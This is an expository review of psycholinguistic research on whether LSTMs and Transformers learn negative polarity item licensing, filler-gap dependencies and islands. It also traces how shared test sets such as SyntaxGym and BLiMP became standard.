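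A rival account uses non-veridicality. A context is non-veridical if the sentence does not guarantee that the statement inside it is true. "Ann doubts that Bill ate some fish" doesn't entail that Bill ate fish, so the account correctly predicts that "Ann doubts that Bill ate any fish" is acceptable. It has trouble explaining why "Only Bob ate any fish" is acceptable, because "Only Bob ate fish" entails that Bob ate fish. A third proposal is that NPIs mark scope, the part of a sentence to which an expression such as "not" applies. "Mary didn't read a book" can mean that she didn't read one particular book, while "Mary didn't read any book" can only mean that she read none.

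A single account may not be enough, since NPIs do not all behave alike. DeCarlo and colleagues list nine contexts. "Ever" is acceptable in all of them, while "exactly" (as in "None of the students have exactly been getting good grades") is acceptable only with negation. Linguists also cannot rank NPIs on a single scale from strict to flexible, because "yet" is acceptable with superlatives but not in "which" questions, and "any" as an adverb ("any better") shows the opposite pattern.

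### One network, two verdicts

Jumelet and Hupkes extracted 112,299 sentences from Google Books in which a word such as "not" or "never" licenses "any" or a related word such as "anything". They used the English LSTM published by Gulordava and colleagues to compare each sentence with a version that lacked the licensor. "Bill did not buy any books", for example, became "Bill did buy any books". The LSTM usually assigned the negative polarity item a much lower probability in the second version.

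Removing a word from a natural sentence can make it less probable for reasons unrelated to the NPI, and in 92.7% of cases even the words before the NPI became harder to predict. Jumelet and Hupkes therefore also replaced "any" with "some". Without the negation, the network gave "some" a higher probability than "any" in about 81% of sentences, so it was responding to the link between "any" and its licensor and not just to the awkward rewriting.

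Jumelet and Hupkes then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to label each word as the licensor, the NPI, or a word before, inside or after the licensor's scope. It got 89.7% of the labels right, compared with 72.5% for a classifier that used only general-purpose word vectors. It was weakest on words after the scope, at 75.2%. They concluded that the network encodes the information about scope that NPIs require.

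Their sentences were fairly easy, though. In 47.2% of them, the NPI was two positions from its licensor, and the effect on probability weakened at longer distances. A network that raised the probability of "any" after every negative word, wherever that word stood, would also have passed the rewriting test, because the rewriting removed the negative word.

*RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, from the same year, tested this possibility with 26 sets of sentences. Some sentences had "no" in the wrong position, as in "The bill that no senator likes has ever found any support in the senate". If a model has learned the rule, a misplaced "no" should not affect the surprisal of a later NPI, but it lowered surprisal, as a correctly placed "no" did. This happened for both "ever" and "any" in both models tested, Google's large LSTM and the Gulordava network that Jumelet and Hupkes had used. The Gulordava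 network may have learned only that a negative word makes a later NPI more likely. The two papers reached different conclusions about this network because only *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* included misplaced licensors.

Human readers make a similar mistake. An NPI without a proper licensor disrupts their reading less when a misplaced "no" comes earlier in the sentence. The networks' error therefore looks partly human if we treat surprisal as a measure of reading difficulty, but it counts against them if we treat surprisal as a measure of grammatical knowledge. Human readers would also fail a test that required a misplaced "no" to have no effect.

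The paper also tested a Japanese LSTM on "shika" ("only"), an NPI that comes before the negative verb it needs. The network learned to predict a negative verb after "shika", but it didn't learn that the verb must be in the same clause. When that clause ended without one, the network wrongly continued to predict one in the main clause.

### Does training on sentence structure help?

If networks misplace licensors because they read a sentence as a flat string, training them on its structure might help. *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (Wilcox, Qian and colleagues, 2019) compared three models trained on the same text, about 950,000 words from newspapers. The first was an ordinary LSTM. The second was a recurrent neural network grammar, the phrase-combining design that had done best on agreement. The third also learned to predict phrase structure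 but did not combine phrases.

Wilcox and colleagues counted an item as correct if the NPI was more probable after a proper licensor than after a misplaced one. For "ever", the recurrent neural network grammar scored 85% and the third model 88%, both significantly better than the LSTM. For "any", no model was significantly above chance, although "any" appeared 727 times in the training text and "ever" only 123 times. They suspect that other uses of "any", as in "I will eat anything fried", made its rule harder to learn. Even in the models trained on structure, a misplaced "no" lowered the surprisal of both NPIs.

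Predicting the structure was enough for "ever", whereas Kuncoro and colleagues had traced the benefit for agreement to combining phrases. The evidence is modest because the test had only 27 items, but it suggests that an explanation of why one design handles agreement better may not apply to NPIs.

### Five methods, one model

Warstadt and colleagues compared five methods by applying each to BERT, an early Transformer. They generated 136,000 sentences covering nine licensing contexts, with "any" and "ever" as the negative polarity items (NPIs). In most contexts, they independently varied whether the licensor was present, whether the NPI was present and whether the NPI's position was inside the licensor's scope. For example, "Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery" is acceptable, but moving "ever" in front of "wonder" makes it unacceptable because "ever" is then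 outside the scope of "whether".

| Method | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability classification | A classifier trained on top of BERT labels single sentences correctly | Perfect on contexts seen in training, uneven on new ones |
| Absolute minimal pairs | The classifier labels both sentences of a pair correctly | Nearly perfect when the pair differs in the NPI, worse for licensor and scope |
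| Gradient minimal pairs | The classifier gives the acceptable sentence the higher score | Nearly perfect almost everywhere |
| Fill in the blank | BERT itself gives the acceptable word a higher probability | 76% to 93% for the NPI, much more variable for the licensor |
| Probing | A probe detects the licensor, the NPI and whether the NPI is in scope | Nearly perfect on the licensor, inconsistent on scope |

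Researchers using only gradient pairs would conclude that BERT's knowledge of NPIs was almost complete, but absolute pairs or probes would lead them to conclude that it was much better at identifying licensors than at identifying where they apply.

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Suppose the classifier gives an acceptable sentence a score of 0.9 and its unacceptable partner 0.7, and counts anything above 0.5 as acceptable. The pair passes the gradient test because the acceptable sentence scores higher, but fails the absolute test because both scores are above 0.5. Any pair whose scores fall on the correct sides of the threshold is also in the correct order, so the gradient score is always at least as high as the absolute one.

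The methods also differ in how much extra training they involve, and only the fill-in-the-blank test used BERT without any. The classifiers could learn about NPIs from their own training examples, so Warstadt and colleagues tested them on contexts left out of that training. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, the score stayed above 0.9 for conditionals and ordinary negation but fell to 0.58 for simple questions.

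Probing for a licensor differs from testing acceptability, because the presence of a licensor does not by itself determine whether a sentence is acceptable. A simple baseline that ignored word order also detected licensors almost perfectly, so BERT's success at this task is little evidence of grammatical knowledge. Probing for scope is more informative, because detecting scope requires at least information about word order.

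The reference answers were less certain for negative polarity items than for agreement, where researchers could usually rely on the verb the writer had used. Warstadt and colleagues asked 20 people to rate each of 500 sentences, and the ratings matched the intended labels 87.3% of the time for "ever" and 78.3% for "any". They suspect that people could often read "any" in its other sense, as in "any cat hunts mice", and so accepted sentences that were supposed to be wrong.

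### Monotonicity and filtered training text

None of these methods showed whether a model groups licensing contexts by a shared property or learns each one separately. In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) tested whether that property could be monotonicity, the direction in which a context allows inferences. They trained LSTMs of the Gulordava design on the same Wikipedia text, then used Warstadt and colleagues' sentences to train probes that distinguish downward monotone (downward entailing) contexts from upward monotone ones.

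The probe reached 97% accuracy across all nine contexts. To find out whether the contexts had anything in common, Jumelet and colleagues then trained it on eight and tested it on the ninth. Accuracy was above 90% for five of the nine, but only 66% for superlatives.

The networks gave the NPI a higher probability in the acceptable context than in the unacceptable one in 72% to 93% of pairs, depending on the type of context. In earlier work, LSTMs had scored below chance on NPIs. Jumelet and colleagues think the scoring may explain part of the difference, because they compared only the probability of the NPI. For a simple question, they checked whether "ever" was more probable after "Did the boy" than after "The boy did". Comparing whole sentences would also include the probability of "boy" after "the", which has nothing to do with licensing. Their pairs were also easier in one respect, because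 the unacceptable sentences replaced the licensor instead of moving it to the wrong place.

Next, they asked whether the probe and the network relied on the same information. An LSTM has a list of output weights for each word, which it uses to turn its internal state into that word's probability. They ranked all 50,000 words in the vocabulary by how closely their output weights matched the probe's weights. The median rank of 11 NPIs was 9, compared with about 25,000 expected by chance.

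This result has an obvious alternative explanation. The probe read the network's state just before an NPI, so it might have detected only that an NPI was likely to come next. Jumelet and colleagues addressed this by changing the training text:

- They removed every sentence that contained any of 40 NPIs and trained new networks on the rest. The probe still reached 95%, so the networks could learn the distinction without ever seeing an NPI.
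- For each of the nine contexts, they removed only the sentences in which an NPI followed that kind of licensor. The new networks had to extend what they had learned from the other eight contexts. Accuracy fell by between 2 and 15 points but stayed well above chance, for instance dropping from 80% to 65% for conditionals.

I think this is the strongest evidence in the early NPI work that a network had learned something more general than which words occur together. Jumelet and colleagues call the losses slight, but for ordinary negation the median rank of the NPIs went from 28 to 1,152, so the network's use of the shared signal depended a good deal on having seen examples. They also leave open whether the networks learned which inferences a context allows or some other property that these contexts share.

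Simple questions show how a disputed theory makes results harder to interpret. They had the lowest NPI accuracy, and their median rank was 14,124 even with the full training text. The network may have failed, and Jumelet and colleagues suggest that the result reflects the lack of a single licensing word such as "not". But questions are also a standard problem for the theory that supplied the labels, so a network that had learned the correct rule might still not group them with negation. With agreement, researchers could at least be confident that the subject determined the verb's form.

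### Negative polarity items in current models

Güven and colleagues' 2026 test set has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages, most based on naturally occurring sentences. All 12 multilingual models they tested, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, scored above 98% on English. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from only the four before it, scored 62%. Across languages, the newer models averaged 94.5% on pairs that a 5-gram model got right and 87.7% on those it got wrong. Accuracy also fell as the distance between NPI and licensor grew, though less in larger models.

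These pairs remove or replace the licensor, so high scores on them do not show that the misplaced-licensor effect is gone. An automated summary by OpenTrain AI describes a study in which the effect weakened and eventually disappeared as models grew, but the summary draws only on the study's abstract.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, returned to the question of a common mechanism. They used activation patching, a causal intervention that replaces one component's activation with its value from a different sentence. For example, they ran a model on a sentence beginning with "The", inserted activations from the same sentence with "No", and measured how much the probability of "any" or "ever" changed. They tested eight NPI constructions in Transformers from the Pythia and Gemma 3 families.

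The same few components mattered in every filler-gap construction, but the components that mattered for NPIs varied from one construction to another. Kumon and Yanaka take this variation as evidence against a single mechanism based on monotonicity. However, amplifying three components they had identified using filler-gap sentences also improved accuracy on NPIs. These results may mean that models use some of the same mechanisms for sentence structure across constructions but process the meaning of each licensor separately.

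Their finding does not directly refute the 2021 result. They studied Transformers instead of LSTMs, and they measured which components carry information about the licensor, while Jumelet and colleagues examined the network's state just before it predicted the NPI. A model could process "no", "if" and "only" in different components and still arrive at a similar state before "any".

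## What did filler-gap dependencies add, and do models learn them?

Filler-gap dependencies require a model to link a word to an empty position in the sentence, whereas agreement and negative polarity items both involve links between visible words. Wilcox and colleagues noted that this was new when they studied filler-gap dependencies in 2018.

Any number of clauses can also separate a filler from its gap, and the gap can be a subject, an object or the object of a preposition. The same kind of link occurs in questions, in relative clauses ("the robot that the student made \_\_") and in topicalization, which puts a phrase at the front of the sentence ("This robot, the student made \_\_"). Many linguists attribute all of these to one mechanism. Islands limit where that mechanism applies, so one experiment can test whether a model has learned both a very general rule and its limits.

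Linguists had argued about those limits for decades. English has about a dozen types of island, with little obviously in common. Adults rarely tell children which questions are impossible, yet children in the same community end up with the same islands. Many linguists concluded that people are born with some of these constraints. In *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (2022), Wilcox, Futrell and Levy cite Noam Chomsky's list of the five most successful proposals about innate grammar from 1955 to 1977. Linguists had used four of the five to explain where gaps can occur. A network that learned islands from text alone would therefore be evidence about how children learn language.

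### Four sentences and one number

The 2018 experiments used two LSTMs from the agreement work, Google's large model and the English model of Gulordava and colleagues. Suppose a model assigns these total surprisals, in bits, to the words after "devoured" in the four versions of a sentence (the numbers are invented):

| Beginning | "a gazelle at sunrise" (no gap) | "at sunrise" (gap) | Difference |
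|---|---|---|---|
| I know that the lion devoured | 30.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| I know what the lion devoured | 31.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

Replacing "that" with "what" makes the filled position 1.5 bits more surprising and the gap 2.5 bits less surprising. Wilcox and colleagues call the combined effect the wh-licensing interaction:

$$(31.5 - 30.0) - (17.5 - 20.0) = 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 \text{ bits}$$

The 14-bit difference between the two sentences with "what" overstates the filler's effect. The endings differ by 10 bits even after "that", partly because one of them has two extra words, so only the remaining 4 bits are due to the filler. "What" therefore multiplies the odds of the ending with a gap, relative to the ending without one, by 2⁴, or 16.

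The effect can be as small as 1.5 bits even in a model that has learned the rule perfectly. "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle" becomes grammatical if "with \_\_" follows, so "a gazelle" doesn't yet make the sentence ungrammatical.

If the interaction fell from 4 bits to 1 in an island, the filler would only double the odds of a gap. Wilcox and colleagues counted any statistically significant reduction as evidence that a network had learned the island, although a fall to zero would have been stronger evidence. They chose the looser criterion because people don't reject every gap in an island, and reading experiments show that their expectation of a gap weakens inside islands but doesn't always disappear.

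Both networks passed the basic tests. The interaction was positive for gaps in subject, object and prepositional positions, and adding up to 12 words between filler and gap had little consistent effect on it. The interaction fell sharply when the sentence already had another gap, as in "I know what \_\_ devoured \_\_ at sunrise". It should fall there, because one filler normally goes with one gap. A 5-gram model had an interaction of exactly zero.

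### Which islands the networks learned

The table shows whether the interaction was significantly smaller in each type of island than in a comparable sentence without one.

| Island | Unacceptable example | Google model | Gulordava model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause with "whether" | I know what Alex said whether your friend devoured \_\_ at the party | Yes | Partly |
| Adjunct (a clause of time) | I know what the guests got angry after the waiter put \_\_ on the wrong table | Yes | Yes |
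| Relative clause in the object | I know who the family bought the painting that depicted \_\_ last year | Yes | Yes |
| Relative clause in the subject | I know who the painting which depicted \_\_ fetched a high price | With "which" but not with "that" | Yes |
| Prepositional phrase in the subject | I know who the painting by \_\_ fetched a high price | No | No correct contrast |

The bottom row needs a comparison with objects, because English allows a gap in the same kind of phrase when it is part of an object ("I know who the family bought the painting by \_\_ last year"). The Google model linked fillers to gaps in both subjects and objects, while the Gulordava model treated both as islands, so neither had learned the difference between them.

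"Partly" refers to an ambiguous result. In the Gulordava model, the interaction was significantly smaller in clauses with "whether" than in clauses with no introductory word ("Alex said your friend devoured \_\_"). It was also smaller than in clauses that began with "that", but the difference fell just short of significance, with *p*-values of 0.052 and 0.071. Wilcox and colleagues describe this as gradient learning of the island in their results but list it as a failure in their conclusion. With only 24 items, the data don't clearly support either description.

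The Google model had over ten times as many hidden units as the Gulordava model and far more training text, but its results were no more human-like. Wilcox and colleagues inferred that larger models and more training bring diminishing returns beyond a certain point. Like the 2016 conclusion about agreement, their inference was an extrapolation from very few networks, and later models did much better. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sentence pairs for three types of island. GPT-2 preferred the acceptable sentence in 95% of pairs, and GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every type.

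### A general rule or surface statistics?

In the same year, Chowdhury and Zamparelli reached a more negative conclusion than Wilcox and colleagues. They compared the probabilities of whole sentences. As expected, their network gave the island violation "What did you see the lion that caught \_\_?" a lower probability than the statement "You saw the lion that caught the gazelle". But the probability of "Did you see the lion that caught the gazelle?" was between the two, although that question has no gap and is acceptable. They concluded that the network was responding to the complexity of the sentence and the position of its parts.

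Wilcox, Futrell and Levy object that whole-sentence probability reflects several things at once, since a network could have learned islands correctly and also have separate, perhaps mistaken, expectations about yes-or-no questions. The four-sentence design avoids this problem because any general difficulty of a complex clause affects the sentences with "what" and "that" equally and cancels out.

One version of the complexity explanation is still possible. A network may lose track of the filler when it enters complicated material, which would shrink the interaction even if the network had not learned island constraints. The best check is to compare "that" clauses with "whether" clauses, because the two are equally complex but only the "whether" clause is an island. The difference was significant for the Google model but not for the Gulordava model, so there was good evidence against this explanation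 only for the Google model.

Chaves (2020) argued that such networks had learned filler-gap dependencies very imperfectly and had probably picked up surface regularities instead. One test is whether extra training on one filler-gap construction helps with others, as it should if the network uses one rule for all of them. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2020) used this test in a simulation of priming, the tendency of people to process a sentence more easily after reading one with a similar structure. According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026), such studies found some evidence of a shared representation of the dependency but none of a shared representation of its constraints. A network could therefore generally expect fillers to have gaps, but rely on unrelated patterns to handle different islands.

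Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, added either topicalized sentences or clefts, such as "It was the gazelle that the lion ate \_\_", to the training text of LSTMs. Neither addition improved how the networks handled the basic dependency or islands in other constructions. This counts against a fully general rule in those LSTMs. It doesn't rule out partial sharing, since a network may use a common mechanism for frequent constructions and still learn little about them from extra examples of rare ones.

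### Sentences with two gaps

The argument from the poverty of the stimulus holds that children could not learn certain rules from what they hear, so they must be born with relevant knowledge. To test it, researchers need a learner without innate grammar. An earlier computer model by Pearl and Sprouse learned islands from speech directed at children, but its input was already divided into phrases, so critics could reply that the grammar was in the input.

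Wilcox, Futrell and Levy argued that language models avoid this objection because the models' internal connections start from random values and engineers use the same designs for data as different as handwriting and protein structures. They tested recurrent networks and Transformers on seven types of island and found that the models learned many of the constraints. They presented this as evidence against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for filler-gap dependencies.

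Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, accept that models handle simple cases. They tested two constructions in which an additional gap makes an otherwise unacceptable sentence acceptable:

- **Parasitic gaps.** "I know who John's talking to \_\_ is going to annoy you soon" is unacceptable because its gap is inside a subject. Removing "you" creates a second gap and makes the sentence acceptable: "I know who John's talking to \_\_ is going to annoy \_\_ soon".
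- **Across-the-board movement.** "I know who John met \_\_ recently and is going to annoy you soon" is unacceptable because only one of the two joined phrases has a gap. With a gap in both, it is acceptable: "I know who John met \_\_ recently and is going to annoy \_\_ soon".

A model that had learned only "no gaps inside subjects" would do well on ordinary island tests but fail on parasitic gaps. Lan and colleagues generated 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement, and tested seven models on them. Two of the models learned from 8.6 million words of speech to children, which is about ten months of a child's experience at 11 million words a year. Two others learned from 90 million words of Wikipedia, or about eight years' worth. GPT-3's training text was equivalent to more than 10,000 years.

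They first compared the probabilities of the next word in the two versions. After "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy", a model passed if it gave "soon" a higher probability than "you". GPT-3 passed on 40.9% of the parasitic-gap items and 71.6% of the across-the-board items. No other model exceeded 18.1% on the former or 30.1% on the latter, so the others gave the wrong word the higher probability on most items.

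This comparison has the same problem as the 14 bits in the gazelle example. "You" is a very common word and may be likely after "annoy" whatever came before. Lan and colleagues therefore also used a relative criterion. Let Δ be the surprisal of the continuation without a gap minus that of the continuation with one. A model now passed if Δ was greater after "who" than in a matching sentence with "that". Rearranging the terms gives

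$$\Delta_{\text{who}} - \Delta_{\text{that}} = [S(\text{who, no gap}) - S(\text{that, no gap})] - [S(\text{who, gap}) - S(\text{that, gap})]$$

which is the wh-licensing interaction. The second criterion thus only requires the interaction to be positive. GPT-3 and another very large model, GPT-J, did well on it, but GPT-2 stayed below 80% and the models with more child-like amounts of text scored much lower. This is stronger evidence against Wilcox, Futrell and Levy than the first comparison, because it uses essentially their own measure.

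Another weakness of the parasitic-gap items is that "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" has a marginal reading in which "who John's talking to" means "the person John is talking to". The same pattern is ordinary English with "what", as in "I know what John's doing is going to annoy you". A model that predicts "you" may be following this pattern, which would lower its score on both criteria without showing that it lacks the rule for parasitic gaps. The across-the-board items don't have this problem.

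### Was the text too poor or the network too weak?

A failure can mean either that the training text contains too little evidence or that the network learns poorly. To distinguish these explanations, Lan and colleagues added 200 examples of the two-gap constructions and their gapless counterparts to the Wikipedia text and retrained the Transformer.

| Construction and criterion | Original text | Enriched text |
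|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, correct word more probable | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, interaction positive | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board, correct word more probable | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board, interaction positive | 56.7% | 97.2% |

The network could improve considerably with better training data, which suggests that the original text was part of the problem. The added sentences were simpler than the test sentences so that memorizing them would help less on the test.

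The added examples still resembled the test sentences. Both sets began with "I know who" or "I know that" and used many of the same words. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass the relative criterion just by expecting words like "soon" after "who" and words like "you" after "that", wherever these occur, and the added examples would have taught that association. The experiment also used a single training run. Lan and colleagues call their support for innateness tentative, and they are more confident that the successes on simple islands don't refute it.

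One learner without innate grammar that acquired the full pattern from child-sized input would refute the claim that the input is too poor. A failure is weaker evidence, because it supports the claim only if a better learner would also have failed. The same problem undermined the 2016 conclusion about agreement.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on both constructions. All except LLaMA preferred the unacceptable sentence in the vast majority of pairs.

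In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, Johnsen (2025) instead asked chat models to rate sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on English parasitic gaps and matched the expected ratings on 83% of English across-the-board items, but only 29% of Norwegian ones. In Lan and colleagues' test, GPT-3 did worse on parasitic gaps than on across-the-board items, so the order of difficulty seems to depend on the sentences or the method.

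Johnsen set the expected ratings at 1 or 5 in advance instead of collecting them from people. Johnsen also lists "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical but later says that such sentences should generally be acceptable. When prompted for ratings, a model can also draw on text about grammar in its training data. Even without these problems, GPT-4's success would be weak evidence about children, because it was trained on far more words than any child hears.

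Yang and colleagues, including Wilcox, trained new models on amounts of text closer to a child's experience. Their Transformers preferred the acceptable sentence in 68% of island pairs after 10 million words and in 82% after 100 million. They cite a study in which children's accuracy on relative-clause islands was 55% at ages three to four and 93% at ages four to five. The children's tasks differed from the models', so the percentages are not directly comparable, but children seem to improve faster. Yang and colleagues conclude that the text contains useful evidence, but that the models use it less efficiently than children do.

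Their scores also need a baseline. On one corpus of 50 million words, the Transformer scored 76% on islands and a 5-gram model scored 72%. On another corpus of the same size the difference was larger, at 72% to 61%. A 5-gram model cannot connect a filler to a distant gap, so it must have used local clues. The unacceptable sentence "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?", for instance, contains the odd sequence "helped like". Scores in the seventies on this test are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned islands.

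### Is there a shared mechanism inside the models?

The probabilities a model assigns cannot show directly whether it handles questions, clefts and relative clauses in the same way. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) looked for a common mechanism inside Pythia Transformers with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters.

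"I know who the man liked" is a complete sentence, while "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". Boguraev and colleagues searched the model's internal activations for a single direction that carried this difference. Copying the value along that direction from the first sentence into the second made the model predict a full stop instead of "him". They then learned such directions from some constructions and applied them to others, using seven in all.

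The directions transferred to other filler-gap constructions. In sentences with one clause, they affected these constructions significantly more than they affected two controls at every position tested. One control was subject-verb agreement. In the other, the verb determined whether a full stop or "him" came next, with a full stop after "ran" and "him" after "liked". The directions had less effect on this control, so they were not simply making the model expect a full stop.

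However, transfer was uneven. It was stronger when both fillers were people or both were things, a distinction that standard accounts of English filler-gap dependencies don't include. Mechanisms tended to transfer from common constructions to rarer ones that resembled them. There was little transfer to topicalization, which is both rare and unusual in form. Howitt and colleagues had tried to teach a general rule with clefts and topicalization, so their choice of constructions may have made transfer harder to find. They also used LSTMs and measured the effect of extra training, so both results can be true.

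Transfer from sentences with one clause to sentences with two was also weak. It was above chance up to the first subject, fell at the first verb and partly recovered by the second verb. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that the model cannot tell the two types of sentence apart until it reaches a verb such as "said", which introduces another clause. This may explain where transfer fell and recovered, but the result still limits the claim of a general mechanism, because a defining property of filler-gap dependencies is that they can cross any number of clauses.

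Kumon and Yanaka (2026) found the same few components at work in every filler-gap construction they tested, which supports the case for a shared mechanism. Both studies used Transformers trained on far more text than a child encounters, so Desai and Nair looked for a shared mechanism in a smaller model trained on up to 100 million words of child-appropriate text. They compared wh-questions, which are common, with topicalization, which is rare in speech to children.

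Desai and Nair's score is the logarithm of the factor by which an intervention shifts the odds towards the intended next word, so zero means no effect. For wh-questions, the score was about 0.8 after 1 million tokens (words or parts of words), only about 3 after 10 million, and 10.6 after 100 million. They match 10 million tokens to the experience of a child between two and five. After 100 million tokens, directions learned from wh-questions scored 6.2 on topicalization, and directions learned from topicalization scored 7.8 on wh-questions. The two constructions had therefore come to share some directions, although each still responded more strongly to its own. Topicalization, the rarer construction, transferred better, contrary to what Desai and Nair had predicted from the earlier work.

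Desai and Nair's data support the claim that the model they tested learns filler-gap dependencies more slowly than children, who show sensitivity to them at about 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that human learners need built-in biases specific to language, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Children also learn from the sound of speech, their surroundings and other people, and the experiment can't show which difference matters. Desai and Nair add that punctuation may have affected their results, because the expected next word after a gap was always a full stop or question mark.

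### Islands that people partly accept

The traditional rule for joined phrases forbids a gap in only one of them, but people accept some sentences that break it. They generally reject "I know what she hates art and loves \_\_" but accept "I know what she looked down and saw \_\_". A test that marked both as unacceptable would penalize a model for judging the second sentence as people do.

In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) used existing ratings from 442 people, about 20 for each combination of phrases. They calculated the wh-licensing interaction for 33 combinations in 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. The models' intermediate responses were therefore at least partly human-like, and a strict yes-or-no standard would have hidden the agreement in this construction.

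In three of the models, they then found that directions learned from ordinary embedded questions also affected the sentences with joined phrases. The effect was larger where the model linked the filler to the gap more strongly. Boguraev and Mahowald interpret this as one general mechanism that islands block to different degrees.

To find what causes the blocking, the researchers trained a second set of interventions that made unacceptable sentences behave like acceptable ones. The models' positions along the directions these interventions changed also tracked intermediate cases not used in training. In GPT-2, "and" had different values when it joined successive actions ("crept up and stolen") than when it joined items in a list ("meat and bread"). This suggests that the two uses of "and" differ in meaning, which psychologists could test in people.

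The blocking directions may reflect a simpler surface cue in the first verb phrase. A basic classifier given only that phrase separated all 16 of the clearest acceptable and unacceptable combinations. Many of the acceptable ones begin with a verb that takes no object, such as "looked". Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that they cannot rule out this kind of cue.

### Disagreements about facts and about standards

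Some results appear to contradict each other only because they were scored by different standards. After retraining, a Transformer passed 5.3% of parasitic-gap items when Lan and colleagues required the correct word to be more probable. The same model passed 65.5% when they required only a positive interaction, which means that the filler shifted the model's predictions in the right direction.

Studies of islands disagree in a similar way. Yang and colleagues found above-chance performance after 10 million words of training. They report that Chang and colleagues (2025), using stricter tests, found that models trained on 10 to 100 million words had not acquired "whether" and adjunct islands. Researchers must also choose whether a weakened interaction is enough to count as learning an island or whether it must fall to zero. Zero is a doubtful target because people's own judgements vary. Boguraev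 and colleagues raise the same question about mechanisms, since researchers have not agreed on how consistent a causal effect must be before it counts as a rule.

Other disagreements are factual, and better experiments could resolve them. Researchers can test whether a network stops tracking fillers in all complex clauses or only in islands, and whether a mechanism transfers between constructions when the model and method stay the same. For Transformers, the evidence already favours a partly shared mechanism over a separate pattern for each construction.

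The innateness dispute involves ordinary islands as well as parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement. Large models' success with ordinary islands is now well established, but it doesn't show that a child-sized amount of text is enough to learn them. No model in these studies has reliably learned parasitic gaps or across-the-board movement from that much ordinary text, and we don't know whether a better learner could.

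## How did a few test sets become the standard?

The early studies of agreement, NPIs and filler-gap dependencies were hard to compare because most teams collected their own sentences and chose their own scoring rules. Between 2018 and 2020, three projects produced shared test sets that anyone could run on a new model without first designing an experiment.

### From templates to benchmarks

Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen built the earliest of these for *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*. Linzen's 2016 experiments had used sentences from Wikipedia, where hard cases are rare. Parsers can help find hard cases, but they make more mistakes as sentences become more complex. Marvin and Linzen therefore generated sentences from templates. The simplest template combines "the" with a noun from one list ("author", "pilot") and a verb from another ("laughs", "smiles"). A program generates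 every combination and pairs each sentence with a version that has the wrong verb form. The templates produced about 350,000 pairs from fewer than 200 words.

The pairs covered agreement, reflexive pronouns and NPIs, so the scoring had to change. The usual agreement test compares two forms of the next word. That doesn't work for "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here", because they differ in their first word but the second becomes unacceptable only at "ever". Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of whole sentences instead. They could then score all three phenomena the same way, by the percentage of pairs in which the acceptable sentence was more probable.

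Another obstacle was that few people could both design a controlled linguistic experiment and run a large neural network. *SyntaxGym* (Gauthier, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a website where linguists could submit tests and engineers could submit models, and it ran every model on every test. The site opened with 8 models and 33 test suites drawn from earlier research.

Each model came with software that split sentences into words in a fixed way and marked the words the model didn't know. Differences in these steps can make even the same model hard to evaluate on different datasets. They may explain why two teams had reported such different error rates for Google's model on the same agreement task.

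SyntaxGym could also require a model to get several comparisons right to pass a single item. In one agreement test, the model must give "knows" a higher probability than "know" after "The farmer near the clerks", and the reverse after "The farmers near the clerk". A model that always favored plural verbs would get half the comparisons right but fail every item. Random guessing would pass a quarter of the items.

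Hu and colleagues used 34 test suites in their 2020 assessment, and 13 of them came from Marvin and Linzen's material. They found that their tests covered 16 of the 47 phenomena in an introductory syntax textbook.

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, for broader coverage. They complained that earlier studies used different metrics and covered too few constructions to support general conclusions. Their list of related work has six studies on subject-verb agreement, five on NPIs and six on filler-gap dependencies or islands, but only three each on pronouns and on the kinds of object that verbs accept, with some studies counted more than once. They suggest that coverage was narrow because collecting minimal pairs took too much work.

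BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 12 phenomena. It used syntax textbooks as a guide to what linguists consider important. Even so, 28 of the 67 sets test subject-verb agreement, negative polarity items, filler-gap dependencies or islands.

| | Marvin and Linzen | SyntaxGym at launch | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 350,000 pairs | 33 suites, typically of 20 to 30 items | 67,000 pairs |
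| Source of sentences | Templates, under 200 words | Earlier experiments | Templates, over 3,000 words |
| Text compared | Whole sentences | Critical words or regions | Whole sentences |
| Requirement for passing an item | One correct comparison | Often several | One correct comparison |

Warstadt and colleagues checked BLiMP's labels by asking people to choose the better sentence in five pairs from each set, or 335 of the 67,000 pairs. Twenty people judged each pair, and the majority agreed with the label 96.4% of the time. Individuals agreed less often, 88.6% of the time, so a model that scored 92% would be above or below human performance depending on which figure a researcher used.

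### Why did researchers reuse them?

A researcher who tests a new model on BLiMP can compare it with every model that already has a score. With a new test, someone has to run the older models first. BLiMP's advantage therefore grows as more people use it.

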